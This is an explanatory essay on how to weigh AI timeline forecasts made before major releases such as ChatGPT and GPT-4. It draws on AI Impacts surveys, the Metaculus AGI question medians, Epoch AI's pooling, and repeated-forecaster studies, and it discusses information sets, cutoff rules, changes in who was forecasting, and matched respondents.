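# How to treat AI forecasts made before major releases such as ChatGPT and GPT-4

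## What a forecast knew and when it was made

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give either a date by which they see an even chance of arrival or probabilities for several years. The estimates come from surveys, forecasting contests and mathematical models, and readers who want a single number often combine several. Combining them got harder after 2022 because, within about a year, AI companies announced several systems that changed what many people thought the technology could do, and many of the careful published forecasts date from just before those announcements.

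Suppose a reader in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, wants to know what AI researchers expect. An obvious source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Between June and August 2022, 738 machine learning researchers responded to the survey, and almost all of its questions were ones AI Impacts had helped to ask in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. The survey is serious work and less than a year old, but its respondents answered before ChatGPT was released. The reader can accept the 2060 forecast as it stands, adjust it slightly, guess what the same people would say now, or set it aside.

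The difficulty lies in the respondents' information set, which is everything a forecaster knew when making a forecast, including published results, private knowledge and whatever the person happened to have noticed. A paper published in March is not in the information set of someone who still hasn't heard of it in July. Two people who answer the same question on the same day can therefore be working from very different evidence. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) disclosed that the underlying model came from a series that had finished training early that year. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its public release, so an OpenAI employee forecasting in September 2022 could have known much more about it than an outside academic forecasting on the same day.

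A forecast's date is only a proxy for what the forecaster knew, and readers often use the wrong one. Sorting the following forecasts by year of publication would misplace all of them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) appeared in June 2022, the month AI Impacts opened its survey, but the researchers it surveyed had answered in 2019, before the first big language models. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) is dated February 2023, but its author took its forecast of 2040 from a website in November 2022. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, nine months before Hadshar (2023) described the contest in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

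### Old and new forecasts in one number

An aggregate combines many forecasts into one, for example by taking their median or weighted mean. The 2060 figure is an aggregate. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average crossed 50%. These respondents all answered within the same eight weeks.

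Aggregates of aggregates are less tidy. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the best-known timeline forecasts and asked its own staff how far they trusted each one to be well calibrated. It turned the answers into weights. Five of the forecasts rested on judgment rather than on an explicit model:

| Forecast | When made | Weight | Chance of advanced AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI | 2021 | 0.12 | 44% |
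| AI Impacts survey | June–August 2022 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher | 2022 | 0.17 | 60% |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting website | 11 October 2022 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Samotsvety, a team of proven forecasters | January 2023 | 0.40 | 60% |

Epoch AI pooled the five probabilities by taking a weighted geometric average of their odds. It converted each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), raised those odds to the power of their weight, and multiplied the five results together. For 2050, the product is about 1.34, or a probability of 57%.

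That arithmetic makes no adjustment for age, so a forecast from 2021 enters on the same terms as one from January 2023. Age affects the result only to the extent that the staff considered it when they chose their weights. Epoch AI's review originally included a Samotsvety forecast from September 2022. When Samotsvety published a newer forecast with markedly shorter timelines, Epoch AI substituted it but left the other four at their 2021 and 2022 values, even though later Metaculus readings existed. The pool therefore mixed forecasts made before and after ChatGPT's release.

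Keeping old forecasts in a pool will mostly shift its average towards later dates. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that every group of experts it examined had brought its estimates forward in recent years. Averaging would remove most of the error if old forecasts erred in random directions, but these revisions all went the same way. This is a reason to worry about old forecasts, but it doesn't prove that the newer ones are right, and 80,000 Hours thought none of the forecasts especially reliable.

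### The releases

A capability shock is an AI release or result that shows abilities many forecasters did not expect so soon. Expectations differ, so the same release can be a shock to some people but not to others. Six announcements matter most for forecasts from 2020 to 2023.

- May 2020, GPT-3. OpenAI's language model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. As *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed, it could take on a new task from a few examples typed in as text, with no retraining.
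- 29 March 2022, Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that a model of 70 billion parameters, given far more text to learn from, could beat models several times its size.
- April 2022, PaLM. Google's model of 540 billion parameters worked through arithmetic problems in several steps and explained jokes.
- May 2022, Gato. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained one network on 604 tasks. With a single set of weights it played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm.
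- 30 November 2022, ChatGPT. Anyone with a browser could now hold a conversation with a capable language model, free of charge.
- 14 March 2023, GPT-4. OpenAI reported top-level scores on the bar exam and other standardized tests, according to Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*.

The Chinchilla paper examined how to divide a given amount of computing power between model size and training text. Earlier work had advised a laboratory with ten times the computing power to make its model 5.5 times larger and its training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a little over threefold each. They tested this with a model that used the same computing power as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and outperformed it across a wide range of tests. The big laboratories had therefore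 been using their hardware badly and could build better systems without buying more. This was a substantial correction for forecasters who extrapolate from computing power, but hardly anyone outside the field heard about it.

ChatGPT's release mostly changed who could use this kind of model. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, an existing model trained to follow instructions, and built it on a model that was months old. A researcher who already worked with OpenAI's models had less to learn from ChatGPT than someone who had never tried one, so the forecasts the two made before the release presumably need different corrections.

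A pre-release forecast is one made before a particular release and not revised since, so the label has to name the release. AI Impacts opened its survey on 12 June 2022, after Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato came out. Its results are therefore pre-release for ChatGPT and GPT-4, but post-release for everything above them in the list, though a given respondent may not have read about Gato.

### What the questions ask

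People often apply the label artificial general intelligence (AGI) to forecasts about very different questions. Two AGI forecasts may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to when they were made.

AI Impacts asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, with no human help, could do any task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both milestones depend on feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

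Respondents in 2022 put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2060 and full automation of labor (FAOL) at 2164. On a natural reading, the two should nearly coincide. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and they say they do not know the cause. They point to differences in how the questions were asked. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the FAOL question followed questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon.

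Forecast dates for the same milestone depend on how the question is framed. Half the respondents named the year by which the milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half estimated the probability of reaching it by a given year. In 2023, the first group's answers implied an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

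Metaculus asks about something narrower: a single system that passes a fixed list of tests. Under Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), the weak AGI question, which opened on 18 January 2020, the system must

- reliably pass a Turing test (a test of whether judges mistake it for a person) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reading called the Winograd Schema Challenge, or on a comparable one;
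- reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, in under 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so a combination of four specialist programs would not qualify. For instance, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem.

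The strong AGI question opened on 23 August 2020 and sets a higher bar. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives the terms. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio, with judges who are trying to unmask the machine. It must average 90% on a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also, given suitable robot hardware, assemble a scale model of a Ferrari from instructions. The programming test dates from 2021, so Metaculus must have amended the wording after the question opened, and any forecast made before the change was based on different terms.

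An early article that cites "the Metaculus AGI forecast" may mean either the question on weak AGI or the one on strong AGI. The weak AGI question is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, but its web address still contains an older title that says "artificial general intelligence" instead of "weakly general AI". The two forecasts were 12 years apart on 31 October 2022, when, according to Hadshar, the community's median was 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI.

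Neither Metaculus question is about whether machines can do everyone's work. A system could pass every test on the weak list, all of them fairly short, and still be unable to do an office job for a week. The 2028 figure and the survey's 2060 come from the same half-year, so the difference between them must come from the questions and who answered them, not from newer information.

A release's relevance to a forecast also depends on the question's wording. The strong AGI question requires an average of 90% on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, and GPT-4 closed most of the gap a year later with 86.4%. Neither score shows whether an AI could assemble a model Ferrari, which the question also requires.

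### Four treatments and two kinds of cutoff

If a forecaster has issued a new forecast since an old one, it is sensible to use the new one, as Epoch AI did with Samotsvety. Forecasts that nobody has revised are harder to handle, and there are four ways to treat them.

Exclusion gives pre-release forecasts no weight in the aggregate, so that beliefs made outdated by a release don't affect the current estimate. Down-weighting gives them less weight, on the view that they still contain some information the newer forecasts lack, such as the judgment of people who haven't been asked again. Adjustment means changing an old forecast to what the forecaster would probably say now before using it, which keeps the forecaster's general outlook while accounting for news they didn't have. Retention as a record means keeping the forecast unaltered as evidence of what people believed at the time, so that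 later readers can check its accuracy. An analyst can combine retention with any of the other three, for example by dropping a forecast from today's average but keeping it for scoring.

The first three also need some way of deciding which forecasts count as old. An event-based rule treats forecasts as out of date once a named event occurs, to tie the decision to a change in what forecasters could know. A calendar-based rule uses only a forecast's age, through a fixed window or a gradual decay, so the analyst doesn't have to judge which releases were important. The two rules can produce very different cutoff dates. With ChatGPT as the named event, the AI Impacts survey went out of date on 30 November 2022, not quite four months after it closed. Under a two-year window, it stayed current until August 2024, when GPT-4 had been available for well over a year.

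## How the Metaculus AGI forecasts moved from 2020 to 2023

Any cutoff an analyst chooses should fit how forecasts moved around the releases, and Metaculus shows that movement most closely. Its forecasters can revise at any time, so each of its two AGI questions has a continuously updated figure, whereas a survey gives one reading every year or every few years. According to Metaculus, the figure it displays, called the community prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. A forecast stays in the median until the user changes or withdraws it. Many older values of the community prediction survive because bloggers and forum users recorded them at the time.

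### The low of 2020 and the rise of 2021

The weak AGI question opened in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Its median was then about 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and only about 20 people were forecasting. The median fell to 2032 later that year, but two people who replied to Leong's forum post *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) give different months. Greg Colbourn puts the low in August, and a user called AllAmericanBreakfast gives the same value for November. Both may be right, since the median could have stayed near 2032 from August to November. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a column on forecasting, gives 2033 for 2020 and no month.

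80,000 Hours reports that in 2020 Metaculus forecasters placed AGI 50 years away, around 2070. That figure comes from the strong question, so it doesn't contradict the low of 2032. The strong question opened three months after GPT-3, so it has no forecasts from before GPT-3.

GPT-3 came out between the readings of 2050 and 2032 and probably caused some of the fall, though a median of about twenty forecasts moves easily. The median then rose, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that a big release shortens timelines permanently. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives a weak median of 2036 on 8 February 2021, with the middle half of the probability between 2029 and 2059. Colbourn puts it as high as 2047 by October 2021. The passage of time explains little of this rise of about fifteen years, since someone who always answers "twelve years from now" moves their date only one year later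 each year.

Colbourn guessed that forecasters had been waiting for GPT-4 and it hadn't come. One commenter on Robert_AIZI's *GPT-4* (2023) had seen GPT-2 arrive in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and was surprised when 2021 passed without a successor. If many Metaculus users also expected a new model that year, they would have taken its absence as a sign that progress was slower than they had thought, and lengthened their timelines.

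### The fall of 2022 and early 2023

On 12 April 2022 Leong reported that the weak median had dropped six years, to 2036. *Mantic Monday* put it at 2033 on 18 April. *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), a blog post with a running log of the question, shows it moving from November to June 2032 in under three hours on 19 April. By 21 April it stood at 30 January 2032, bringing the total drop to more than ten years.

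The forecast for strong AGI also moved earlier. A reply in Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) gives the forecasts on 20 April as 2032 for weak AGI and 2045 for strong AGI. The Decoder reported, in an article written after GPT-4, that the strong median had been in mid-2057 about a year earlier. A rationale from a team in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, quoted by Hadshar, also implies a starting point of about 2057, since it put the strong forecast at 2042 after a drop of 15 years "in recent months".

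Ten days after GPT-4 came out, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported that Metaculus was forecasting weak AGI in a little over two years.

| Reading | Weak median | Strong median | Notable releases since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2022 fall | October 2042 | mid-2057 | | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Chinchilla, PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2 | Leong |
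| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 | | Gaensbauer |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | | Gato | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Stable Diffusion, another image generator | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | | ChatGPT | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | GPT-4 | Leong |
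| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | | The Decoder |

The last two rows differ by about half a year on weak AGI and by a year or more on strong AGI. These gaps may mean very little, because Leong rounded the figures and the medians were moving by months within a single day the previous spring.

Most of the movement came before ChatGPT's release. By the end of October 2022, the weak median had completed about 14 years of its 17-year shift from October 2042 to January 2026, and the strong median about two thirds of its 26-year shift. Over the six weeks that include ChatGPT's launch, the weak median moved by between two and fourteen months, depending on where in 2028 it started. The blogger who kept the log checked the forecast to see whether ChatGPT had "moved the needle" and concluded that any effect was small.

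But that reading came only nine days after the launch. The median still contained forecasts that nobody had revisited, and people need time to try a new system. An anonymous commenter on Leong argued that outsiders were right to wait for public access, because earlier news about AI had sounded like the promotion of cryptocurrency scams and people had to use GPT-4 to tell it apart from a much-advertised disappointment such as IBM's Watson. The fall of more than two years between December and late March could therefore be a delayed response to ChatGPT, a prompt response to GPT-4, or both.

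Comparing forecasts over a shorter period leaves less room for other causes of a change. The day after GPT-4's announcement, the commenter on Robert_AIZI who had expected it in 2021 read before-and-after values off the graphs of six Metaculus questions. By Robert_AIZI's count, four of the six forecasts had moved to earlier dates. Reading graphs by eye is imprecise, and such a short period misses forecasters who took two weeks to revise.

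### Where the break lies

The date of any structural break in the series (a sudden change in the process that generates the data) matters when deciding which forecasts are old. Several commenters on Leong looked for a break in the strong question and reached different answers from the same plot.

Gabe M fitted one straight line to the whole history, which showed the forecast date getting 5.5 years closer each calendar year. If extended, the line had the forecast date meeting the current date on 9 October 2025. Another commenter, gwern, instead saw an inverted V, with the date drifting later through 2021 and then dropping steeply. The peak was at about December 2021, which puzzled gwern. Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato and DALL-E 2 would have been obvious candidates to explain a turn in February 2022 or later, but none of them was public in December. The drift toward later dates also seemed odd, because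 gwern thought 2021 had been a good year for the view that larger models keep getting better.

Gabe M then refitted the line using only values from 2022 onward, which steepened the slope to 16 years per year and moved the predicted arrival of AGI up to October 31, 2023. A third commenter, dsj, preferred to describe the forecasts as a step, with a slow rise, one steep revision in early 2022, and then a fairly flat or gently falling period.

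Each of these models builds in an assumption about how or when the forecasts changed. A single line has no break, so it combines the rise of 2021 with the fall of 2022 and gets the speed of both wrong. A fit that begins in January 2022 assumes that something changed then. The step model allows for a break but places the whole change at one moment, which can lead readers to treat the nearest release as the cause. The two extrapolated dates for AGI were almost two years apart, and both have passed with the question still open.

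The strong question's median moved from about 2057 to 2045 around April 2022, which looks like dsj's step. It didn't stay flat afterward, moving another five years earlier by the end of October and roughly seven more by the following March. The weak question gives some support to an early turn, since its median had already moved from 2047 in October 2021 to 2042 before the April papers. The spring releases can't explain that earlier move, even if forecasters revised slowly, because old forecasts that linger in a median only delay its response to news.

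dsj doubted that anyone could name the month, since some values from early 2022 were later than some from late 2021. If there had to be a cause around December, dsj suggested chain-of-thought prompting, the technique of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, which was starting to attract attention. A break somewhere between October 2021 and April 2022 is about as much as the readings support, and a cutoff rule that depends on the break would have to live with that half-year of doubt.

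### New forecasters in April 2022

The account above doesn't allow for composition change, in which an aggregate moves because different people are forecasting rather than because anyone changed their mind. While the median on the weak question was falling in April 2022, AllAmericanBreakfast pointed out that about 60 more people had started forecasting on it within a few days, an increase of roughly 20%. Basil Halperin, replying to the same post by Leong, counted a rise from 284 forecasters to 354 over a month and asked whether existing forecasters had shortened their timelines or new people with shorter timelines had joined.

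An invented example shows how much new forecasters can move the median. Ten people forecast the arrival of weak AGI in 2028, 2031, 2034, 2038, 2040, 2044, 2048, 2055, 2065 and 2080. The median is 2042, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. Two newcomers then forecast 2030 and 2032. The middle two answers are now 2038 and 2040, so the median is 2039. If the aggregate also counts each newcomer twice because their forecasts are recent, the median drops to 2036, six years earlier than the original median, even though none of the first ten people changed their forecasts.

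Suppose 60 people join 300 existing forecasters, and all 60 give dates earlier than the new median. Without recency weights, the new median falls at the 40th percentile of the original forecasts instead of the 50th, which is the furthest that 60 newcomers could lower it. The size of that shift in years depends on how widely the original forecasts were spread, and recency weights would make it larger. If the newcomers held the same range of views as the original group, the median would hardly move. These numbers are illustrative, and the real influx may have had a smaller effect.

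80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus draws its AGI forecasters from people unusually interested in AI. *Mantic Monday* notes that many of them read LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a constant topic. In early April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, announced there that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. The column doubted that DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla were bigger advances than GPT-3 had been, and found it strange that they should cut the forecast time remaining from twenty years to ten. It suggested there might have been an information cascade, in which people in a close-knit group take their cue from one another's alarm. A cascade could bring in worried newcomers as well as change the minds of long-time forecasters, so it overlaps with the explanation that the mix of forecasters changed.

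A shift in the forecast can still be informative when it comes from a change in who is forecasting. As Halperin said, newcomers bring information too, and in a market where people stake real money, it wouldn't matter whether old or new traders moved the price. Metaculus forecasters had no money at stake on this question, so it is harder to know whether 60 people had studied the new papers or were just following the general mood.

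The problem extends beyond April. The Decoder counted 747 forecasters on the weak question in spring 2023, so more than half had joined since Halperin's count a year earlier. Readers can use the series to measure how far the median moved in a given period and to rule out a release as the cause of an earlier movement. The median alone doesn't show how much each of several releases days apart contributed to a fall, or how much of the fall came from newcomers rather than from people who changed their minds. Forecasters who follow AI closely may have expected a release, so a small movement doesn't prove that it carried little information for everyone else. Separating the effects of newcomers and changed minds requires forecasts from people who answered the same question both before and after an event, and the published median doesn't isolate those. The 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers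 at least cover a broader group, one before ChatGPT's release and one after.

### The questions in late 2026

Since 2023 the medians have stopped moving in one direction. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2 May 2027 in July 2025, 23 June 2028 by June 2026, and 3 September 2027 a few months later. The median for the strong question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was July 2032 in August 2025 and 2033 in February 2026, when 80,000 Hours noted that it had risen by two years in a year.

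The most recent Metaculus forecast for strong AGI is 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. For weak AGI, the same range is September 2026 to November 2029. Each question now has at least 1,800 forecasters.

After GPT-4's release, The Decoder reported a median forecast of January 2026 for Metaculus's weak AGI question. That month has passed, and the question is still unresolved. The current median is within two months of the one in the blogger's log for 9 December 2022. Even the 2028 forecast from October 2022, made before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, is closer to the current median than the January 2026 forecast is.

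## Whether the same people changed their forecasts

If matched forecasters, people who answered the same question before and after an event, gave different answers, they must have revised their forecasts. A change in the Metaculus median isn't enough to establish this. Hardly anyone tracked matched forecasters across ChatGPT's release. Most of the evidence comes from repeated surveys of similar people or from small teams whose membership changed between rounds, and in each case something besides the date changed.

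### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

The largest comparison uses two separate samples of AI researchers. AI Impacts repeated its summer 2022 survey between 5 and 24 October 2023, almost eleven months after ChatGPT's release and seven months after GPT-4's. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, up from 738 in 2022. Grace and colleagues kept most of the questions the same, including those on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).

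| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

In little more than a year, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested both changes among the respondents who had named years for given probabilities. The average wait for HLMI, with extreme answers trimmed, fell by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), and the wait for FAOL fell by 37.5 years (13 to 62). Chance differences between the samples are therefore unlikely to explain either fall, though the size of the FAOL change is very uncertain.

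The two samples contained different people, and AI Impacts recruited them differently. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at those two conferences or at four other venues. Some people probably answered both times, but the published comparison doesn't match their earlier answers to their later ones. The 13-year change could therefore in principle come from a change in who answered, and so may some of the movement on Metaculus.

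Two checks make that unlikely. Within the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at the original two conferences with people who had published only at the new venues. The two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months and their FAOL dates by about six years. The newcomers made up around 42% of the sample, so they could have accounted for perhaps two or three years of the 48-year change in the overall FAOL date.

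Where respondents studied matters more. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. But even replacing a sample that had no such graduates with one made up entirely of them would have moved the date by only about 11 years, and nothing suggests that the sample's makeup changed nearly that much.

Self-selection is harder to rule out. Only 17% of the people contacted in 2022 responded, and 15% in 2023. Researchers excited or alarmed by ChatGPT may have been more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI. The invitations described the topic vaguely to limit this. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample. Most of the 13-year change probably reflects a real shift in opinion among researchers who publish at these venues.

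It is much less clear how much of that shift ChatGPT caused, because the same period included the release of GPT-4, two widely publicized open letters about AI's dangers, and the first serious moves toward regulation in several countries. A researcher could have shortened their timeline after using a chatbot or after seeing famous colleagues sign a letter.

By contrast, the HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 came out in that time. The expected wait shrank from about 45 years to 37, mostly because six years had passed. The date for a 10% chance became four years later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. GPT-3 probably helped to bring the weak AGI median on Metaculus forward in 2020, but it had no visible effect on the researchers' main forecast two years later. With readings only in 2016 and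 2022, a temporary change in between could have gone unnoticed.

### The same researchers in 2016 and 2019

One study resurveyed the same AI researchers, but it ended before GPT-3. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey and repeated the HLMI question with its original wording. They received 84 replies and could match 49 to usable answers from 2016. In 2016, those 49 people gave even odds of HLMI by 2062, and three years later they moved that date to 2076.

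Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of 289 researchers, whose combined answer was 2060. They recalculated the 2016 figure by the same method and got 2058. The people who answered both surveys gave a date 14 years later the second time, a shift that anyone comparing only 2058 and 2060 would have missed.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. The fresh sample was asked about an easier target, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, which could have hidden a similar lengthening. The panel's 14-year change was also not statistically significant. A test comparing the panel's answers in the two surveys gave a p-value of 0.03 among people who gave probabilities for fixed years. Among those who named years for fixed probabilities, the p-value was 0.86, which is no evidence of change.

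Matching each person's answers also doesn't prevent bias when some participants don't reply. People who had studied in Asia, who tend to expect HLMI sooner, made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't. This difference can't have caused the 49 who replied to change their answers, but it makes them a poorer guide to how the other 303 would have changed theirs. Because forecasts vary so much, the hundreds of unmatched answers from 2022 and 2023 are stronger evidence of whether forecasts changed than the 49 matched ones.

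### Forecasting teams around ChatGPT's release

Samotsvety, the forecasting team whose estimate carried the most weight in Epoch AI's pool, comes closest to being the same group of people forecasting before and after ChatGPT's release. Samotsvety (2022), published that September, gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. The team calculated this by dropping the highest and lowest forecasts and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Eight members forecast again on 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT came out. Samotsvety (2023) describes the participants in the two rounds as "very similar".

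In January, the team's average forecast was a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, seven years away. The team had previously assigned that probability to the next 20 years. Six of the eight members gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2039 or an earlier year, and the other two chose 2050 and 2060. The team didn't publish a new figure for late 2042, the end of the original 20 years, but a straight line between its averages for 2030 and 2050 gives about 52%.

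A change of one or two members could hardly have produced this rise. In September, individual forecasts for the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. By the same interpolation, the lowest of the eight January forecasts was about 36% for late 2042, higher than September's combined figure. Most members must have raised their estimates considerably, unless several sceptics left, which would be hard to reconcile with a nearly unchanged group.

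Samotsvety gave several reasons for the revision. Members had had more time to think, including about whether they were hearing a biased selection of arguments. They had moved away from general statistical rules for events that have never happened and toward imagining AI progress year by year, with possible interruptions such as a war over Taiwan. They had also used the latest AI systems a lot, seen what other people built on them, and read that Microsoft was negotiating a new investment in OpenAI. Only this last group of reasons concerns news, so part of the revision might have happened without any release, just because Epoch AI had asked them to look at the question again.

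Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments), ran an exercise that is harder to interpret. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters separately reviewed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070. They gave a probability for each of the six steps in its argument. The first step, the timelines premise, was that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities, the capacity to plan, and strategic awareness. The median probability for this step was 67.5%.

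Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the superforecasters challenged each other's views and more people joined in. It reopened the questions for a last round of updates in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release. The median for the timelines premise was now 80%, and the median for the whole catastrophe had risen from 0.3% to 1%.

The median could have risen from 67.5% to 80% without anyone changing their forecast. The original 21 answers ran from 5% to 91.5%, and the two lowest answers above 70% were both 80%. Adding four newcomers with answers above 80% would have been enough to raise the median to 80%. Good Judgment's summary doesn't give the number of newcomers or show their answers separately.

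The higher figure for catastrophe is also hard to attribute to a release. Medians rose for the first three steps but fell for the last three, which concern whether misaligned systems would do great harm and permanently disempower humanity. The product of the six medians fell from about 0.9% in September to 0.2% in May, while the directly reported overall figure rose. The two need not match, but a threefold rise in such a small number is weak evidence of a shared change of view when the product of its components fell.

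Team discussion alone can also change forecasts substantially. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. According to Hadshar, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for "advanced AI" shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. When forecasting closed on 31 October, the median was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for all experts.

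The organizers surveyed the participants again between November 2022 and February 2023. ChatGPT came out during those months, but the survey asked different questions from the tournament, so it doesn't provide the missing before-and-after comparison. In the tournament, "advanced AI" meant a system that could pass a set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The follow-up asked about AI that could cheaply substitute for human labor in full, or transform the economy to a similar degree, and the superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070. They seemed drastically more sceptical than in the tournament, almost certainly because the follow-up described a much harder target.

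The organizers repeated one question exactly, which asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2100. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the follow-up. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%. But only 10 experts answered the question in the tournament, compared with 58 in the follow-up, and the number of superforecasters rose from 34 to 78. The follow-up also offered no reward for accuracy, and many people may have completed it before ChatGPT's release.

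The superforecasters' answers in the follow-up were inconsistent. They gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as growth above 15%, but only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, even though the period to 2100 includes the years to 2070. A change of a quarter of a point is not meaningful when the answers are this inconsistent.

Samotsvety's revision is evidence that a group of experienced forecasters could change its forecasts a lot within months, with almost no new members. The fall in the Metaculus medians between October 2022 and March 2023 could therefore have happened without newcomers. The revision doesn't show what happened in April 2022, when the weak AGI median fell fastest, because Samotsvety's first forecast came later.

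### Matched forecasters in 2025 and 2026

The best data that follow the same people over time come from after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the panel's first wave, in summer 2025, with those they gave in its eighth, from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

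The repeated question was about AI's impact by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Participants gave each level a probability, and the institute calculated each person's expected level. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

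Of the experts and superforecasters, 74% ended within one level of where they had started, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Large increases in what people expected from AI therefore outnumbered large decreases by only about four to three. Comparing medians without matching respondents would have hidden most of this disagreement. Because of the disagreement, the average revision would also be a poor guess at what any particular person now believes.

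The typical answer can change even when the average moves only a little. In 2025, 38% of the matched experts thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", and by 2026 53% did. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". These changes don't show whether their AGI timelines moved, because a person can expect AI to matter more by 2040 without expecting AGI any sooner.

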